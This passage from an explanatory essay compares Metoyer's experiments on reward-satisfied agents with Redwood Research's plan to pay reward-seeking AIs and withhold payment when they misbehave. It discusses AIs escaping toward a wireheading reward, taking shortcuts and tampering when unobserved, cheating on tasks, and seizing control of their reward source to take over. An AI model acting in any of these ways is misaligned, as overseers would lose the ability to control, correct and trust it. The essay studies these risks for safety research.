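It also isn't clear how developers would tell which models they could satisfy. A guaranteed score would satisfy only a model that wants reward for its own sake, and *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026) explains that current tests can't distinguish such a model from one that wants reward as a means to something else. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) calls the approach "currently quite speculative" and says that getting the AI to trust developers is a major barrier.

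### Self-service and conditional payment

Metoyer's agents could satisfy their needs at any time, regardless of what else they did. Under Redwood Research's plan, the developers provide what satisfies the AI and withhold it if they catch the AI misbehaving. Being satisfied can leave the AI with little reason to work, but it still has a reason to behave. A wireheading trap that rewards an AI after it escapes gives it a reason to escape.

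Metoyer's charge for each reset and the threat of losing the payment both make a shortcut less attractive, but only if someone can detect it. If an AI is sure that nobody will notice its misconduct, the payment is effectively unconditional. A designer who can charge for every reset could probably disable the action instead, so a charge is most useful where people can notice tampering but can't prevent it.

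Metoyer's agents failed while they were learning, but Redwood Research mainly proposes to satisfy AIs after training, when doing so no longer changes the deployed model. Metoyer's result therefore isn't direct evidence against the plan. It becomes more relevant if developers keep training the AI on the work it does for them, and Redwood Research expects satisfaction to be less effective in that case.

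With GRPO, this could go wrong when one answer in a group scores far below the rest. Suppose acceptable work earns 0.99 and excellent work earns 1. In a group with four answers of each kind, GRPO rescales the small difference and gives advantages of −1 and +1, so training still favours excellent work. Now suppose the developers find that one of the acceptable answers was produced by cheating and give it 0. The excellent answers then have an advantage of 0.39 and the remaining acceptable ones 0.36. Training would strongly discourage that cheating but would hardly distinguish excellent from acceptable work. Metoyer suggests that a frequent satisfaction signal might similarly crowd out a rare task reward in language models, but nobody has tested this.

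A sufficiently capable AI could also take control of whatever provides its reward, so that developers could no longer withhold it. Even if developers had always provided the reward, the AI might see some risk that they would stop, and taking over could become the most reliable way to secure it. Redwood Research accepts that satisfying an AI can't keep it under control indefinitely. The plan is meant for AIs that are useful enough to help with safety research but still doubt that they could take over.
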